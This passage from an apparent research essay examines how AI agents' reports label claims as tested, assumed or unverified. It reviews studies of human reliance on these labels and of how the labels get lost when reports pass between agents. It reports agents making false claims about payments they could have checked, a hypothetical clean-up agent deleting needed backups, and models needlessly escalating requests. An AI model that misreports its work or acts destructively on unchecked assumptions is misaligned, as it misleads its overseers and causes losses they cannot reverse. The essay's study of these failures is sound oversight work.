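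The four groups of 48 differed only in how they were shown the model's uncertainty. One group saw none. A second saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw the answer as a diagram of a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model had been when generating it.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Checking, compared with no score | Own answers correct |
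|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4% | | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | Fewer link clicks and web searches | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI significantly more often. Scoring each argument left agreement unchanged but more than halved the odds that people clicked a link to check (odds ratio 0.42). None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

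Of the three displays, the one that scores each argument is most like a labelled report because it marks separate claims. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to have summarised everything important. A developer could react the same way to a neat list of labelled claims.

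Basis labels might not have this effect, for two reasons. First, the scores were the model's own estimates of its confidence, which are often too high. Unlike the label "unverified", they didn't indicate whether anyone had checked anything. Second, people who saw a score for each argument checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the group without scores showed no significant difference. The scores may have directed the remaining checks towards the answers that needed them.

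Even so, the better aim didn't produce better answers, possibly because the questions were too hard. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, that person attempted verification but didn't succeed at it.

### Evidence works better than an explanation

An agent can support a label by showing the output of a check or by explaining why the claim holds. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared similar kinds of support in a different task. They gave 162 members of the public 15 facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had prepared plausible errors, so on average 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants marked each one correct or incorrect.

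One third of the participants had the full article. Another third had the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as the best matches for the extracted fact. The last third had an explanation from a language model. The instructions described the model as a second AI that checks the answer, but the researchers had prompted it to justify whatever answer it received. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer.

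The published averages don't state how many wrong answers people accepted, but they allow an estimate. Let r be the share of right answers that people accept and m the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

- Acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3m
- Accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, acceptance was 86.5% and accuracy was 80.8%, so m is about 60%.

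| Support | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Right answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 84% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 98% |

People given explanations and people given the article didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in confidence in their judgements. The explanation group scored nearly as well because most answers were right and it accepted nearly all of those. But it also accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as the article group, and wrong claims matter most to a developer reading a report.

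The extra errors came mainly from answers that summarised several parts of an article, such as the main finding. On simple facts, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. An agent's claim that nothing else broke is more like a summary than a simple fact, since it combines many facts.

The three paragraphs were a good compromise, although people who were given them also rejected more correct answers. Irons and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of help people got. Passages save the reader a search but leave the decision to them, while an explanation also recommends a decision.

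The experiment is limited evidence about labelled reports. The researchers removed results from people who hadn't opened the supporting information, so the figures describe only readers who look at the evidence, and many wouldn't. The participants had no stake in the data, and the researchers had asked for explanations that argued for wrong answers. But an agent defending its own work is in a similar position, because it has already concluded that the claim is true and its explanation will usually support that conclusion.

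Similarly, in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, sources and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. For the export, this favours quoting the timing command's output, with the row count, over explaining why the new query should be fast.

### When unmarked claims look checked

Marking some claims can change how readers treat the others. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in a 2020 study of warnings on false news stories. As *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, people who see warnings on some stories trust the unmarked ones more because they assume those stories have passed a fact check.

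Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked for similar side effects with labels on AI-generated images. They showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI-generated images, as lawmakers who require such labels hope. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims paired with labelled AI images.

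These labels record how a picture was made, and a true story can have an AI-generated illustration. The participants still took the label partly as a judgment of the story. Readers could treat basis labels the same way.

Both studies concern news or images, which people scroll past and which anyone may have posted. A developer reading an agent's report has asked for the work, knows the project and can question the agent. These differences might weaken the effect, or they might strengthen it, because a developer has more reason than someone reading the news to believe that somebody has reviewed every line.

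Suppose the export report marks the production running time as "unverified" and adds, without a label, that the job still sends an email when it fails. The developer could easily conclude that the agent had checked the email, because it was so careful about the running time. The three-label scheme avoids this if every claim gets a label. A format that marks only the doubtful claims is shorter but creates the conditions for this mistake.

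Even if an agent labels every claim in its report, the labels don't cover what the report leaves out. A developer who sees that the agent has disclosed one assumption may believe it has disclosed them all. The agent can try to prevent this by saying what it examined, for example "Searched for uses of `region_code` in this repository only". Nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

General warnings are a poor substitute for specific labels, and labelling every line "unverified" amounts to a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task.

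### When a label should change what the reader does

Ignoring a label can be sensible, because checking takes time too. Let p be the chance that a claim is false, L the loss if the reader relies on it and it is false, and c the cost of checking it. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that always finds the error replaces that with the cost c. The reader should therefore check if:

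p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and relying on a false claim leads to 200 minutes of repairs. Checking then saves time on average if the claim has more than a 5% chance (10/200) of being false. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 3% of the claims an agent labels "tested" are false, and 20% of those it labels "unverified". Relying on a tested claim then leads to an average of 6 minutes of repairs, and relying on an unverified one leads to 40. The reader would save the most time by checking only the unverified claims.

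If 8% of the tested claims are false, relying on one without checking it loses the reader 16 minutes on average. Checking takes less time than that, so the reader should check the tested claims too. The label then no longer affects what the reader does, although it still accurately shows which claims are riskier.

A report with eight tested claims and two unverified ones shows what this is worth. The table gives the total expected cost, in minutes, of three ways to handle it:

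| What the reader does | If 3% of tested claims are false | If 8% of tested claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 128 | 208 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 100 |
| Checks only the unverified claims | 68 | 148 |

Without labels, the reader can't use the third option. In the first column, the best remaining choice is to check everything, so the labels save 32 minutes. In the second column, checking everything is best with or without labels, so they save no time. They might still help a reader who has only half an hour, by showing which claims to check first.

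Labels affect the decision to check a claim only when the threshold, which is the time a check takes divided by the time lost if the claim is wrong, lies between the two failure rates. With a 10-minute check and failure rates of 3% and 20%, labels matter when the loss is between 50 minutes (10/0.20) and about 333 minutes (10/0.03). Below that range, neither kind of claim is worth checking, which fits the developers who let agents run freely on prototypes. Above it, both are, which fits the developer who approved every line for production.

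Real checks also miss errors. If a check finds only a share d of them, the condition becomes p × d × L > c, and the threshold rises to c / (d × L). A check that catches 80% of errors would raise the 5% threshold to 6.25%, and one that catches 40% would raise it to 12.5%. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught roughly 80% of wrong answers with retrieved paragraphs and 40% with explanations. A quick check that misses many errors can therefore be less worthwhile than a slower one that catches more. Dividing the time per answer by the share of errors caught gives about 41 seconds for the paragraphs and about 62 for both the full article and the explanation, so the explanation's speed gave it no advantage over the full article by this measure. The comparison is rough because the researchers timed only the answers that people judged correctly.

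Readers have to estimate the probability p that a claim is wrong, and a label should affect that estimate only as much as the accuracy of past labels justifies. A developer who has found two false "tested" labels in a month may raise their estimate from 3% to 8% and go back to checking everything. A false label can therefore do more harm than the error it hides, because the developer stops relying on the accurate labels too.

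### Length, order and number of labels

Labels are worth reading only if they save more time than they take to read. In the ten-claim report they save 32 minutes, or about three minutes per claim, which leaves time to read the full record of each claim. On a prototype where a mistake loses 20 minutes, even one sentence per claim may be too much. The agent should give one line to a claim that the reader wouldn't check anyway, and include conditions and evidence only for claims near or above the threshold for checking. A detail such as the row count can determine whether a claim is worth checking.

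The order should follow the expected gain from checking, p × L − c. The numbers below, for the export, are invented:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Cost of checking | Expected gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other service reads the removed column | 10% | 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| The production export takes under ten minutes | 50% | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
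| 42 unit tests pass | 3% | 200 minutes | 10 minutes | −4 minutes |

The claim about the column comes first, although it is much less likely to be a problem than the running time, because a broken billing service would take longer to repair and one message could settle the matter. An agent that ordered claims by its own doubts would put the running time first. But the agent usually doesn't know how much harm an error would do, and the developer does. A project's instructions could therefore list the most serious consequences, such as lost data or a broken service elsewhere, and ask the agent to put claims about them at the top. Readers who skim, as many of the interviewed developers did, would then see the column before the passing tests.

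The same calculation limits how many labels are useful. An extra label is useful only if it leads the reader to do something different. "Tested" and "unverified" do so when the threshold lies between their failure rates. "Assumed" does so because asking a colleague often takes less time than running a check. If an error would lose 200 minutes, a two-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above 1%. A label such as "mostly tested" would leave the reader with no obvious action, so the agent should split the claim instead. Word-by-word shading, the extreme case of fine marking, increased agreement with the AI in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues but did not improve participants' answers.

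A team can also avoid relying on each reader's attention. Yang and colleagues suggest building questions about a report's claims into existing review, testing and deployment steps, and some of the people Anthropic interviewed had added approval points within long tasks. For the export, the project's software could block the release until a named person had either run the job on a full-size copy or accepted the risk. The label would then affect the release even if nobody read the rest of the report. People may learn to click through such a step as they do with other warnings, so it should be reserved for the few claims that would cause serious harm if they were wrong.

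## What happens to the labels when another agent reads the report?

Many reports go to another agent before a person sees them. For example, a coordinating agent splits a task among several agents and combines their reports. When a long task outlasts one session, the next session starts from the last one's notes. Yang and colleagues point out that the report is often the only account a later agent has of the earlier work.

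An agent is less likely than a busy developer to skip a line. But it usually passes on its own summary of the report, and that summary can leave out labels.

### One assumption, three handovers

Suppose the export agent works for a coordinating agent and labels the removed column correctly. The later messages in this invented example get a little shorter each time:

| Handover | What the next agent receives |
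|---|---|
| Export agent to coordinating agent | "Assumed: no other service reads `region_code`. Searched this repository only. Any service that reads it will fail tonight." |
| Coordinating agent to the next day's session | "Export rewritten, 42 unit tests pass. Removed `region_code`, assumed unused elsewhere." |
| That session to a clean-up agent | "Export finished. Removed the unused column `region_code`." |

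The clean-up agent is told to free storage, so it deletes the old backups of an unused column. The developer can no longer restore the column, which was still possible the day before.

The coordinating agent left out the scope of the search and the consequence of being wrong. The next session reduced the assumption to an adjective, "unused", though none of the agents was trying to mislead anyone. Because "unused" no longer has its own line, there is no obvious place for a label, and a model that checks the summary claim by claim could easily miss the assumption.

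Software that manages an agent's memory can have the same effect. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. In four constructed sessions, someone mentioned early on that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. She later lost the role, but nobody mentioned this in the session. Both products stored her promotion as a flat statement, with nothing to show that it might be out of date. An agent that used this memory to decide on access requests wrongly granted 11 of 16 with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the session included the correction, both products updated the fact and the agent made no wrong grants.

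Four invented sessions can't show how often this happens. But the claim "no other service reads the column" could go out of date in the same way if another team started using the column a month later.

### Sending the status along with the claim

An obvious remedy is to pass the label in its own field. Cao and Dou (2026) tested a version of this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. From FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they chose claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and passed each one through five agents in a row. Each agent was a fresh call to a small open-weight model, which had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next agent. No new evidence entered the chain.

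The researchers compared four conditions. In two, the same model filled all five places, and they repeated this for each of five models. In the other two, the five models took turns in the fixed order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. One condition in each pair passed on only the text of the claim, while the other passed on a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of earlier handovers.

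An agent's output counted as preserving the record only if it passed five checks:

- It was valid JSON, a structured text format, with a claim in it.
- It gave the same support status that the agent had received.
- It gave the same source.
- It kept the evidence.
- The history and the number of handovers were right for that stage.

The fifth agent's outputs compare as follows:

| Output of the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
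|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original claim | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Keeps the claim but adds to it | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Share of the text that is unsupported addition | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |
| Passes all five checks | | 91.5% | | 99.9% |

Agents that received the record therefore asserted much less that was new or different. It isn't clear that the status label was the reason, because the record differed from plain text in several ways and the researchers didn't test any part of it separately. An agent that has to fill in a field for the claim may copy the sentence. In the one-model chains, the gap was already there at the first agent, where 74.7% of outputs kept the original meaning with text only and 98.1% did with the record.

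The agents also only had to restate the claim. In the export example, a result like this would give some reason to expect the clean-up agent to repeat "assumed", but not to expect it to leave the backups alone.

The checks compare each output only with the record that the same agent received, so the 99.9% in the last row doesn't reflect earlier losses. One stage earlier, only 64.6% of Mistral's outputs had passed. The stage figures imply that about 64% of claims passed at all five stages in the mixed chain, and between 52% and 84% in the one-model chains. Mistral kept the original meaning in 95.8% of its outputs, so at least 31% kept the meaning but failed to preserve some other part of the record. Cao and Dou don't break the failures down by check, and some may be as minor as a wrong handover count.

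### Does the label change what the next agent does?

Kwon also tested decisions. An agent approved or refused expenses using a remembered budget that was out of date and too high. When the memory stated the budget as a fact, all five models made the wrong decision about two-thirds of the time. Kwon then added a label to the effect that the figure was an earlier record that nobody had reconciled:

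| Model | Wrong decisions, budget stated as fact | Wrong decisions, with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 66% |

The label had little effect on two of the five models. A direct instruction not to trust the memory cut wrong decisions to zero for four models and to 6% for Llama. But in a similar task about access requests, where the memory was correct, every model given this instruction escalated every request instead of deciding. The milder label also caused needless escalation, at rates from zero for Qwen to 74% for Haiku.

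The wording may also matter. In another test on access requests, a false statement about someone's role led to almost no wrong grants when the sentence itself described the role as recorded but never verified. "Probably" was less effective, with three of the five models still granting 24% to 40% of requests. This favours writing "nobody has checked whether another service reads `region_code`" over putting a soft tag beside a confident sentence.

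Agents did best when they could check the memory against another source. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that contradicted the wrong memory, and they decided every case correctly without escalating. The directory was always right in this test, but real second sources are sometimes wrong. All of these tests use small sets of constructed cases, and several of the models are old. Still, an assumption in a handover is probably more useful if it comes with a way to check it, such as the names of the repositories to search.

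### Do agents check a claim when they can?

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that could often look up the facts they wrote about. In 20 year-long simulations, agents ran competing vending-machine businesses, usually four at a time, and exchanged 2,583 emails. The researchers used a model to extract factual claims from the emails and a program to compare them with the simulator's log.

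Of the false claims, 84.5% were about past actions. There were 137 false claims about payments and 70 about product transfers. An agent could check any payment claim by opening its bank ledger. For every false payment claim, the sender had read its ledger at some point before making the claim, and in 73% of cases it had done so within the previous simulated day.

Transfers were different because no tool listed them, and the inventory tools showed only current stock. Even so, 51% of the false transfer claims came straight after the sender had checked its inventory, compared with 16% of the true ones. An agent using basis labels might have labeled such a claim "tested" because it had just run a tool, but the tool couldn't show whether a past transfer had happened.

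In only 20.5% of the 755 emails with a claim that a tool could settle had the sender checked at least one such claim immediately beforehand. Claims that followed a relevant check were false more often than the others (44.1% versus 29.1%), but after the researchers adjusted for the type of claim and the model, the difference could have been due to chance. Agents may be more likely to look things up when a situation is already confusing.

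The sender made all of these checks. The study didn't measure whether an agent that received "I have paid you" looked for the money, so it gives only indirect evidence about receiving agents. Its agents also worked for rival businesses, which gave them a motive to mislead that a coordinating agent's helpers wouldn't normally have. The main judge found no confirmed intent to deceive in the reasoning behind the false factual claims, although it could read only summaries of that reasoning.

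If agents don't reliably consult a ledger about their own payments, they probably won't reliably open another agent's work record unprompted. The evidence is thin, but it supports telling the receiving agent which claims to check and which record to check each one against.

### What a handover note needs

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested handover notes in coding. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a second agent finish the task from each point. The second agent received the files alone, the files and the full log, or the files with one of two kinds of note. One kind was free-form, and the other had fixed fields, including the files changed, the evidence from tests, what remained uncertain and what the second agent should verify. Software filled in some of these fields from the logs.

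With either fixed-field or free-text notes, the three successor models took 20–46% fewer steps than with the files alone. They also solved slightly more tasks, but the gain was statistically clear for only one model. The fixed fields did no better overall than free text. The full log saved the most steps (57–59%), but it made the median opening prompt 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for the notes.

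The researchers told every successor to treat the note as historical evidence and to inspect the files before relying on it, so the experiment can't show what happens without that warning. Even with the warning, one model did slightly worse on some unfinished tasks when it had a note. The researchers attributed this to missing evidence or too much trust in the first agent's interpretation.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested longer chains of agents on small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each and inherited only a 300-character note from the previous agent. By the end, the chain played about as well as the single agent had after four games, or slightly fewer for two of the six models.

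Most of that loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could also read the full record of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two stronger models, and 40% for a weaker one. These figures come from the ten games in which each model had lost the most.

Asking the writer to label its claims didn't raise the next players' scores. When Liu asked one model to list what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open, they scored 1.57 out of 5, compared with 1.65 after a plain request. With a longer note, asking the writer to mark which rules it had verified led to a score of 3.49, compared with 3.83.

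That suggests a separate list of open questions won't help much, but the result may not apply to labels. The score measured how well the next agent played, not whether it knew which rules were uncertain. The writers were mostly missing rules because one game wasn't enough to work them out, and no layout could supply them. The export agent, however, knows that it never searched the other teams' code and only has to keep that fact in the note.

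Errors also persisted in the same model's chains, where the next note repeated a wrong statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. The record of a failed test can mislead in a similar way. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that stores "API X failed", becomes less likely to try the API again, and so never finds out that it has recovered.

For the export, a note that takes account of these results might look like this:

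- **Established:** 42 unit tests pass on commit 4f2a. The export agent ran them, and nobody has rerun them since. The export takes 6 minutes on a 10,000-row copy. Both entries link to the output.
- **Assumed:** Nobody has checked whether a service outside this repository reads `region_code`. Any that does will fail tonight. To settle it, search the billing team's code.
- **Pending checks:** Run the export on the 3 million production rows. Keep all backups of `region_code` until someone has settled the assumption above.
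- **Work record:** The location of the full log, with an instruction to write the next note from the log and not from this one.

The first entry names the agent that ran the tests. If the label were only "tested", a coordinating agent that copied it would seem to have run the tests itself.

Pending checks are the easiest part to lose because a summary of finished work has no natural place for them. Software could compare each new note with the previous one and restore any pending check that is missing and has no link to a result in the log.

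Researchers have tested only some of these measures:

| Measure | Test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass status, source and evidence in separate fields | Five agents restating claims | Claims changed much less, but no field had a test of its own |
| Fixed fields for evidence, uncertainty and pending checks | Coding agents taking over unfinished tasks | Less work than with the files alone, no better than a free-form note |
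| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | Chains of eight agents in text games | No gain in the next agent's score |
| Write each note from the full record | The same chains | Recovered 40–82% of the loss, depending on the model |
| Give the next agent a second source | Access decisions from a wrong memory | Correct decisions from all three models |
| Name who ran each check | None in these studies | Unknown |
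| Restore lost pending checks by software | None in these studies | Unknown |
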